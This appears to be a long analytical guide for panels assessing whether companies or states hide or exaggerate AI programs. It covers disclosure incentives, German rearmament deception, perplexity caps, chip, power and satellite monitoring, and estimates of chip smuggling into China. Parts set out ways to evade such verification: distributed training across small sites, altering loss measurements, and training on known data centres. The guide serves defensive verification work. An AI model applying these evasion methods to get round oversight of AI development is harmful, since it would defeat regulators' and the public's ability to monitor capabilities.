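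The panel can learn more by asking for access that an honest subject would have little reason to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of companies with a hidden program and 90 per cent of honest companies would refuse to open their software to inspectors. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then barely above 1. If the panel asks only for monthly electricity bills, perhaps 80 per cent of companies with a hidden program and 30 per cent of honest ones would refuse, which gives a ratio of about 2.7.

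### How much silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a firm knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, but says nothing, buyers should assume the worst.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers value every silent firm at the average quality of the silent firms. If all firms are silent, the average is 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by disclosing its quality, which leaves the silent firms with an average of 25. Those above 25 now disclose, the average falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

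Later work added a cost of disclosure, *c*, measured in the same units as quality, which changes the result considerably. A firm of quality *t* that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent receives *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2, the average quality of the firms below it, if it stays silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so every firm below 2*c* stays silent.

With a cost of 5, only firms below 10 are silent. With a cost of 30, every firm below 60 is silent, including many that are better than average. A buyer who wants to avoid the worst tenth of firms starts with a 10 per cent chance of meeting one. A firm's silence raises that chance to 100 per cent in the first case, but only to about 17 per cent in the second.

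For several years, OpenAI, a leading AI company, had a commercial reason to withhold the kind of figure an assessor would most want. It had privately tracked one measure of its models' progress since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief, and published it only in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explaining that publication shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

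The argument also depends on everyone preferring high quality, but a regulator may be more worried by a strong model than by a weak one. Suppose disclosure costs most firms 15 but costs firms above 80 90, because regulators would restrict them. The strongest firms then stay silent, which raises the average value of silent firms and makes silence attractive to middling firms as well. If the strongest firms disclosed, only firms below 30 would stay silent. With them silent, every firm below 60 is too. The average value of silent firms is then 45, which is also what a firm at 60 would get by disclosing, after the cost of 15. One in four silent firms belongs to the top fifth of the market, so an assessor who hears nothing from a firm can hardly tell whether it is weak or exceptionally strong.

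The argument also works only for what a company can prove, and no company can prove that it has nothing better in house. So a company with a weak program may want to reassure regulators but be unable to.

### From hiding to exaggerating: Germany, 1919 to 1939

Motives can reverse during a program. The Treaty of Versailles severely restricted Germany's armed forces after the First World War. Whaley's *Covert German Rearmament, 1919–1939* (1984) divides Germany's evasion of the treaty into three phases, and Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* (2018) follows the German air force through them.

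In the first phase, until 1926, Germany hid both the weapons it had and those it was building. The Dutch manufacturer Anthony Fokker smuggled 120 fighter aircraft and 400 engines out of the country by train, leaving a few airframes for the Allied inspectors to find. In 1922 Germany made a secret agreement with the Soviet Union, under which it trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, beyond the inspectors' reach. It formally discharged the officers it sent there and flew aircraft there disguised as mail planes. The inspectors carried out more than 800 inspections in one six-week period of 1924, but a German liaison office often warned sites that they were coming. Their final report stated that Germany had never intended to disarm, but the British and French governments took little notice.

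After the inspectors left in January 1927, Germany built airfields in remote districts. In 1932 it began to classify its lists of officers, which would have revealed that it had too many. The next year, the new Nazi government invented a story that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets over Berlin and used it to claim that the country was defenceless.

In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and falsely claimed that it was stronger than Britain's. The Germans repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays alongside fighters that did not yet have usable weapons. At air shows they displayed a very fast, hand-built Do 17 bomber; the production version was much slower. They showed the American aviator Charles Lindbergh their factories and let him fly their aircraft. He told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to fight, and the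 British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took that assessment to the Munich conference in 1938.

While the German government exaggerated its air power, it kept hiding its spending. Its public budget reached about 340 million reichsmarks in 1936, and its secret budget more than three billion. Revealing the secret spending would have made Germany look like it was preparing for a major war, while displaying its aircraft made it look dangerous to stop.

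The reversal made sense. A weak Germany that openly broke the treaty risked invasion before it could defend itself. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Robert Knauss, who wrote a plan for the future air force in 1933, saw a bomber fleet as the quickest way through this dangerous period because it would make a preventive attack too risky. Once other countries believed in such a fleet, Germany gained more by looking strong than by looking harmless, and it could get some of the benefit before it had the aircraft.

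British estimates of German air strength were too low for years, then swung within months to being too high. Analysts who had learned to add to Germany's modest claims needed to start subtracting in 1935. British officials may also have had a reason to keep the earlier estimates low. Gordon cites a suggestion by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter that higher ones would have obliged them to act. A panel should ask whether it or the governments that pay for it have similar motives.

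Changes in monitoring can also alter a subject's plans. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how states that want nuclear weapons adapt to the chance of detection. Where detection is likely, they tend to develop civilian technology that they could convert later. Where it is unlikely, they may hide a weapons program. If they care more about speed than about avoiding exposure, they may race openly. A panel should therefore review its list of motives when an agreement begins or ends, when inspectors gain or lose access, or when a program becomes strong enough to frighten its rivals.

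### Limits on AI and the motives they create

A new limit on AI could reverse motives just as quickly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They pointed to perplexity, the measure Pachocki had published eight days earlier, as a yardstick.

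Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Without a limit, a company that misreported its loss would most likely report too low a figure, to impress investors and recruits. Under a limit, a company close to the threshold would gain by reporting too high a figure. The bias in a company's figures could therefore reverse on the day an agreement came into force. Figures published before then are useful for comparison because companies produced them under different incentives.

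Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that limits based on loss would have three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. A developer can shift its loss by changing the training mix or the test format. And a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

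Kaplan's figures illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

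This makes a breach hard to recognise. Suppose a company's reported loss levels off just above the minimum allowed, while its products continue to improve. It may have altered the test to conceal a better model, or it may have obeyed the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning. The pattern is weak evidence of cheating because an honest company would produce much the same one. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays leave out outside checks, whereas Kaplan raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator who ran a secret test text on every company's pretrained models could judge much more reliably.

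Kaplan has motives too, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and the capability index he prefers for these comparisons is Anthropic's own. These motives are a reason to repeat the comparison with an independent index. They don't make his argument wrong, and anyone who has used GPT-4o and o1 can test whether one is better at hard problems.

Legislation could create a similar incentive without using a score. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, as *Reason* magazine reported that November. The bill has not become law. Under such a ban, a company would have more reason to change how it describes a system than to adjust a number. It might tell investors that its AI is helping to design its own successor,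 then tell a regulator that the same system is a coding tool.

Exaggerating the use of AI to investors already has legal consequences. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totalling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that he had told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

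None of these firms was a leading AI developer. Their false or allegedly false claims were about how they used AI, which are easier to disprove than a claim to be six months ahead. The cases confirm that some firms exaggerate to attract investment, but not how many. Enforcement also tends to find overstatement more easily than understatement, because investors who lose money on a product that does not work have a reason to complain, while outsiders may never learn that a company had a better model than it admitted.

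### How little motive proves

Almost every AI company would gain something by misleading somebody, so a motive is only weak evidence of deception. Many executives would profit from falsifying their accounts and do not. Suppose a panel thinks that 5 per cent of comparable companies are playing down their best models. Suppose also that all of these have a motive to do so, as do 90 per cent of the honest companies. The likelihood ratio is 100 divided by 90, or about 1.1, so learning that a particular company has the motive raises the probability that it is playing down its models from 5 to about 5.5 per cent.

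A more specific motive can be stronger evidence. Perhaps 80 per cent of the companies that play down are close to a legal limit, compared with 20 per cent of the honest ones. The ratio is then 4, which raises the probability from the panel's original 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the 5 per cent already came from companies close to the limit, the panel would be counting the same evidence twice and should leave the probability at 5 per cent.

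Failing to find a motive also proves little. American analysts overlooked motives that mattered greatly to Iraq's rulers, and a panel of scientists may know even less about what a foreign ministry fears or what a company's founders have promised their lenders.

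## Ask what a hidden program would show and who controls the view

A subject with a reason to mislead a panel may lack the opportunity or the means to do so. To find out, the panel can start by supposing that a hidden program exists and listing the traces it would leave.

A large AI program needs chips, electricity, cooling, buildings, money and specialists. Its researchers may stop publishing, and it may produce results that no released model could.

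| Trace | Who can see it | How far the subject controls the channel | Can the subject hide it? | Can the subject fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, exporters, customs officers, cloud companies | Little over foreign sellers' records, a great deal after delivery | Partly, through intermediaries | Only at great cost, though it can announce orders it never places |
| Electricity and cooling | Utilities, grid operators, owners of infrared satellites | Almost fully for a state that runs the grid, much less for a company | At small sites | Yes, by running machines that do nothing useful |
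| Buildings | Buyers of satellite images, planning officers, builders, neighbours | Little outside the walls, almost fully inside | Less easily as the site grows | Yes, an empty hall can look like a full one |
| Money | Banks, investors, auditors, suppliers | Almost fully for a secret state budget, less for a company with outside investors | Yes, under another heading | Yes, by announcing spending that never happens |
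| Specialist staff | Former colleagues, recruiters, universities | Partly | If the team is small | Partly, by announcing a larger team than it has |
| Research that stops | Anyone who follows the field | Almost fully | Yes, by continuing to publish lesser work | Yes, by going quiet with nothing to protect |
| Results beyond released models | Nobody, until the subject shows or uses them | Almost fully at first | Yes, by holding them back | Rarely the result, more easily the account of what produced it |

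If a panel suspects that a country or company is hiding an AI program, it should look first at evidence the suspect doesn't control. If it suspects exaggeration, it should look at evidence that is about as hard to fake as to produce for real. Deliveries of foreign-made chips are useful in both cases. The manufacturer keeps its own sales records, and anyone who wanted to fake a delivery of 50,000 chips would have to buy them or get the seller to help.

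### Chips, electricity and buildings

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Even so, outsiders know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but traced only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. For now, a panel may know roughly how many chips a company has without knowing where it keeps most of them.

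Researchers disagree about how much electricity use can reveal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They thought this too little to expose a secret data centre, because about 500 known data centres had capacities above 10 megawatts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after three years the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

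Parshall (2026) is far more hopeful in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The paper considers sites with only 16 H100 chips, which would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. Such a training site would stand out because it runs all night, which keeps its average demand close to its peak. A typical business's average is about half its peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. A utility could flag those few for a visit.

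Parshall's main precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Each site drew roughly as much power as 16 H100 chips. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The precedent is weaker for data centres, because one that pays its bills creates no gap between the two measurements. The utility would have to rely on the pattern of use instead. No public data from the relevant utility equipment was available, so Parshall tested the sensitivity of the meters on a university campus.

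The method also cannot directly find chips that share a meter with a much larger user of electricity, and Parshall does not address sites that generate their own power. Inspectors would have to visit candidate buildings to find shared-meter sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 visits, roughly the number of inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year.

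Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is searching. Scher and Thiergart imagine outsiders trying to find a secret project run by a capable state, while Parshall imagines a country searching its own grid. Grid data could be very useful for detecting a program that a company is hiding from its government, if that government shared the data with the panel. But if the panel suspected the government itself, it could get the data only from that government.

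Satellites depend less on the subject's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports 6,000 to 10,000 H100 chips, depending on how much power is allowed for cooling. Parshall calculates that a very large training run, of 10²⁷ operations over two years, would need about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. If those chips are all in one data centre, a satellite should detect it.

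In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that images of a data centre can show its rough scale but not which computations it performs. They also think that even detailed power readings could not reliably identify those computations. Parshall cites a more encouraging result from Kimpson and colleagues, who could distinguish training a model from running it day to day by how a facility's power use varied over time. A panel could not use either technique to check whether the model in training is the one the company has announced.

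This limits what physical traces can reveal about playing down. A company that wants to conceal its best model can train it in a data centre that everyone knows about. The panel could photograph the site every day and count every chip correctly without learning that the model exists.

### Money, people and silence

Payments leave records with several parties. A company's chip purchases appear in the chipmaker's revenue, and its lenders want to know what they are financing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking whether declared activities make sense for the organisation. If a leading AI company says it spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations, for example, an assessor should ask why. The paper treats financial audits as a supplement because a determined subject can forge documents, although everyone who knows the true figures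 must then stay silent. A state can avoid most of this scrutiny. In 1936, for example, Germany's secret budget was about nine times its public one.

A large staff is harder to conceal than a small one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the report for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the report for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others, such as data centre builders and suppliers' employees. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. If thirty of them left their jobs within a few months and none appeared at a new employer, former colleagues would probably notice.

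Such departures would still be weak evidence, since researchers also leave to found companies that stay quiet for commercial reasons. Headcounts may also become less useful. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and both Baker and colleagues and Scher expect AI to take over more of the work, so a future program might need far fewer people than GPT-4 did.

A sudden stop in publication has exposed a secret program before. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked for articles on nuclear fission in foreign journals and found that they had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The clue was strong because physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission until shortly before and had no commercial reason to stop.

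AI companies do have such a reason, and many have already stopped publishing their methods. A panel therefore learns little from the silence of a company that has been secretive for years. It learns more if a university group with a long record of open work stops publishing on one subject but not on others. Even then, the group may have signed a contract with a company, lost its leading researcher or abandoned a failed idea. A government with a weak program could also easily fake silence by ordering its scientists to stop publishing, in the hope that rivals would draw Flyorov's conclusion.

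### Results from unreleased models

A company may reveal an unreleased model by announcing what the model has achieved. Suppose it says the model found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. A panel that judged the company only by its public products would miss some of the best evidence about its abilities.

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence because other people can check it. Once mathematicians or proof-checking software have confirmed it, outsiders need to trust the company only about how the proof was produced. A company could exaggerate its model's ability by crediting the model with mathematicians' ideas, or understate it by withholding the model's proof or publishing it under a mathematician's name. The company also chooses when to publish, so a proof shows that a capability existed by a certain date but not how long it had existed.

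A released model may be able to produce a spectacular result with enough computing and skilled users, so such a result does not always require a secret model. If a company announces a proof without naming the model, a panel can give the same problem to released models with a similar amount of computing. The panel should use models that have not been exposed to the proof, since they might otherwise repeat it.

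Outside mathematics, the source of a result is often harder to establish. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell quickly whether a scientific, economic or military advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or prohibited AI. A new drug might come from a hidden model or from a good laboratory that has worked on the disease for ten years.

Seeing such a result is also much stronger evidence than not seeing one. Suppose a company with a much stronger hidden model has a 20 per cent chance of publishing a result that reveals it in a given year, and a company without one has a 2 per cent chance of publishing something that looks similar. If the panel sees such a result, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a 10 per cent suspicion rises to 53 per cent. If it sees nothing, the ratio is 80/98, and the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent.

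### Why some researchers would rather track chips

In an early paper on detection, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten methods, five of which governments could use without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, insiders, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They gave at least one way to evade each of the five, and hoped that the strengths of some methods would cover the weaknesses of others. That hope is reasonable only if no single act of concealment defeats several methods at once. Spreading a project over many small sites, for instance, makes it harder to find by both remote sensing and energy monitoring.

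Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory because a training run could be spread across many sites. Large runs have usually taken place in one or a few data centres, because the chips must exchange results constantly. Distributed training reduces how often they must do so, which lets distant sites work on one model. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. A search designed to find one large site could miss all of the smaller ones.

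Scher and Thiergart gave two further reasons. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would intrude on many sites without AI chips, including sensitive government ones. The chip industry has few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories that mattered. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs.

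Inspectors can also count chips. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily show that it has a capability but struggles to show that it lacks one. Counting chips makes the second task easier because the stock is finite. If manufacturers delivered 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors can account for 92,000, a secret project can have at most 8,000 of them. This limit applies only to recorded deliveries, so an assessor must estimate smuggled or secretly made chips separately.

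Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Millions are already in use, and someone would still have to find any that their owners failed to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into watching declared sites, controlling new chips and finding hidden capacity. They argue that as dangerous work comes to need less computing, finding hidden capacity is the first of the three to become unworkable, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more of those to check. In the eight proposals they reviewed, finding hidden capacity received less attention than watching declared sites.

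Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centre construction, with more weight on chips when the suspect is a state. A scientific panel cannot put cameras in a chip factory, but it can compare manufacturers' sales with the capacity that a country's companies declare. If declared capacity fell far short of sales, that would be a better reason for questions than one unexplained building.

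### Work too small to see

Some of the most valuable work in AI needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. By Parshall's figures, eight chips with cooling would draw about 13 kilowatts, half the load of the smallest site in Parshall's paper. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

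Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations change with model size. A secret project might therefore discover a promising method undetected, but need many more chips to find out whether it is better at full scale. Under the agreement Scher envisions, inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods.

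A panel without access to code can look for models that improve faster than their known computing power would explain. Such a gain could come from a hidden advance in methods, but it could also come from better training data or from preparing the model for the particular tests. Scher notes that researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well from the resources that went into a model, so an unexplained gain can justify further investigation but cannot prove a hidden advance. The panel also cannot make this comparison if the subject never lets anyone try the model.

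Automation would make small projects more productive. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because AI systems running in them could think of research ideas, write the code and carry out the experiments. A project would then need chips but hardly any of the scarce specialists whose movements outsiders might notice.

### What a state can hide and a company cannot

A state hiding a program on its own territory can give orders to many of the people who would notice it. The grid operator, customs service and planning office may all answer to the government, which may also be able to stop scientists from travelling and newspapers from reporting. The state can put computers on a military site where high power use and closed gates already seem normal. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to break an agreement could also easily afford the inefficiency of hiding a training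 run, even if it added 30 per cent to the cost.

A state has less control over evidence held abroad. Foreign manufacturers know what they sold, foreign governments have export records, and commercial satellites photograph the country without its permission. India hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests from satellites, but it didn't need to import tens of thousands of specialised parts for them, as a large AI program might. A state that makes its own chips has fewer outsiders who could expose its program.

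A company relies on people it cannot command for permits, a grid connection, construction, loans and supplies, and its employees can leave for a rival. An unexplained 30 per cent rise in its largest expense would also interest its investors. But if the hidden program uses only the company's ordinary data centres, the suppliers and investors may have nothing unusual to report. The company decides who may use an unreleased model and can often limit knowledge of the model's full abilities to the few teams that test it.

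*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online forum post, considers whether an AI company could hide a sudden and very large advance made by AI systems that automate its research. It finds it at least plausible that companies would want to, and lists several reasons they might not be able to. The company might need customers' use of its latest model to improve it, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as the advance grows and more people know about it.

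The first objection is weaker if the company can improve the model without customers, using tasks with checkable answers such as programming. The second may be right but still not help a panel, because, as Harack and colleagues note, a government that learns a secret by spying may keep it to itself to avoid exposing the source. The third depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how long they must keep it. If each of 300 people independently had a one in 1,000 chance of talking in any month, the chance that somebody would talk within six months would be 83 per cent, but with 30 people it would be only 16 per cent.

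Governments and companies may also help each other. If a government regards a company's work as a national secret, the company could gain state protection while keeping its own expertise and chips. A panel assessing such a company should no longer count on the utility, the regulator or the national press as independent observers.

### What it means to find nothing

Once a panel has listed the signs it would expect from a hidden program, as Heuer advised, it must decide how much their absence means. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that one exists, then looks for five signs, such as unexplained chip purchases or missing specialists, and finds none. Assume for the moment that an honest subject would never show any of them.

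If the program exists and each sign independently has a 40 per cent chance of being visible, the chance of missing all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 7.8 per cent. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by that figure lowers the probability of a hidden program from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But if good denial cuts the chance of seeing each sign to 10 per cent, the panel has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five, and the probability falls only to 6.2 per cent.

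The signs may also depend on one another. A panel might check electricity statistics, customs figures, building permits, official accounts and the national press, all of which a single government can control. In the extreme case, either all five would show signs of the program or none would, so checking all five would provide no more evidence than checking one.

| If a hidden program exists | Chance of finding nothing | Probability of a hidden program after finding nothing |
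|---|---|---|
| Five independent signs, each with a 40 per cent chance of being seen | 7.8 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| Five independent signs, each with a 10 per cent chance | 59 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Five signs that appear together or not at all, with a 40 per cent chance | 60 per cent | 6.3 per cent |
| Equal chances of poor denial (40 per cent per sign) and good denial (10 per cent per sign) | 33 per cent | 3.6 per cent |

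The last row is probably closest to a real assessment, because a panel seldom knows how good the subject is at hiding things. If there is a hidden program, the average chance of finding each sign is 25 per cent. A panel that used this average and treated the signs as independent would put the chance of a hidden program at 2.6 per cent after five empty searches. That is too low, because a subject that can hide one sign can probably hide the others. After those searches, there is an 88 per cent chance that any hidden program belongs to a subject with good denial.

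Ambiguous signs weaken the result further. If an honest subject would show each sign 20 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, not seeing it is only modestly reassuring. Suppose there are five independent signs, and a 40 per cent chance of seeing each if the program exists. If none is seen, the final probability that the program exists is 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent if an honest subject would never show the signs.

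The panel should therefore estimate these chances before it searches. It should also choose its next search by who controls the channel. A sixth empty search through the same kind of channel would lower the probability only from the 3.6 per cent in the last row to 3.1 per cent. An empty search of foreign chipmakers' sales records would instead lower it to 2.2 per cent, because that search has a 40 per cent chance of success however good the subject's denial is.

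## Estimate the computing power that is out of sight

Chipmakers' sales records can show that some chips are missing. A panel will also want to know how many more disappeared unnoticed. Nobody can count those directly, but the panel can estimate them much as economists estimate tax evasion, by starting with the known cases and adjusting for the undetected ones.

The best worked example in AI is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely, which US rules generally allow. Tighter US export rules had given smugglers more to gain. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia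 had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each point.

### From known cases to a total

The first route begins with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that someone had diverted chips. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, and the two largest make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

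In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion (about 141,000 H100e) to a company that was sending them on to China. The prosecutors state outright only that $510 million worth arrived, but they also allege that most of the company's orders went there. The next largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, may be in China or somewhere that nobody has checked.

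Epoch AI first corrected for allegations that might be false or overstated. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then cut the total by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting. As a rough estimate, the midpoints of these ranges give about 106,000 H100e from Supermicro and 55,000 from Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 from everyone else makes 191,000, and taking off a fifth leaves about 150,000.

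The correction for undetected smuggling matters much more. If investigators and journalists found a quarter of the smuggled compute, the true total is four times what they found.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total implied by 150,000 confirmed H100e |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 600,000 |
| 60 per cent | 250,000 |
| 80 per cent | 188,000 |

Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 per cent for chip smuggling, influenced by estimated rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considered these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. This is plausible, but the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud also depend on estimates of undetected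 cases.

The report gives the range around that median as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The choice of range makes little difference to the central estimate, but it moves the low end of the table from 188,000 to 250,000. Anyone quoting the low end as a cautious figure would need to know which range the calculation used.

Detection also depends heavily on the channel searched. The research organisation C4ADS searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American chips, worth $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, an average of 140,000 every six months. A panel that had only the contracts would have seen about one chip in 2,500.

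Recent smuggling is harder to count because cases take time to become public. The US Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Any list of known cases will therefore include too few from the latest year, and a panel that doesn't account for the delay could wrongly report a decline.

Epoch AI combined these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting estimate. The median was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

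### From sellers to a total

The other route starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers have to advertise to find customers. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and had direct contact with 25. A month later the *New York Times* described a similar market. One seller told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

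Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. A case near the middle of both ranges would be 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handled about 82 per cent of the trade. That raises the example's total to about 146,000 chips.

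The estimate is very uncertain because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. The low ends of the two ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends give 1.8 million, although neither combination is likely. For 2025, there was less reporting on the number of sellers, so the range had to be wider. There was also evidence of much larger dealers. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China during the three months of the H20 ban, almost $400 million worth through one company. The simulation for this route gave a median of about 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

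This result provides a check on the detection rate. If 700,000 is right and the confirmed cases total 150,000, investigators and journalists found about 21 per cent, close to the assumed 25. But the ends of the range imply detection rates of 65 per cent and 6.5 per cent, so the evidence from sellers gives the central assumption some support but rules out few other rates.

### How independent the estimates are

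Epoch AI combined its two routes by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the known cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either original range because a draw that is too low from one route often offsets one that is too high from the other.

That is reasonable if the two routes go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a panel thinks one of them may simply be mistaken but doesn't know which, it should take half its draws from each without averaging them. A rough calculation then gives a median of about 610,000 and a range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

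The two routes may share some errors, because both depend on what reporters could find out and on similar guesses about which chip models smugglers preferred. Five of the cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. This overlap would not by itself inflate the total, since each route estimates the whole flow. Both routes would also tend to miss a purchase that a government agency arranged quietly for its own use, with no dealer and no indictment. Epoch AI allows for some purchases without dealers, but thinks they are a small part of the trade. Those purchases may still matter most to a panel looking for a secret state program.

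The same caution applies to agreement between published estimates, because one may build on another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, made the first detailed estimate. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100 chips. Its researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two of them may advertise the same servers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started its own estimate from the CNAS figure for 2024.

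| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
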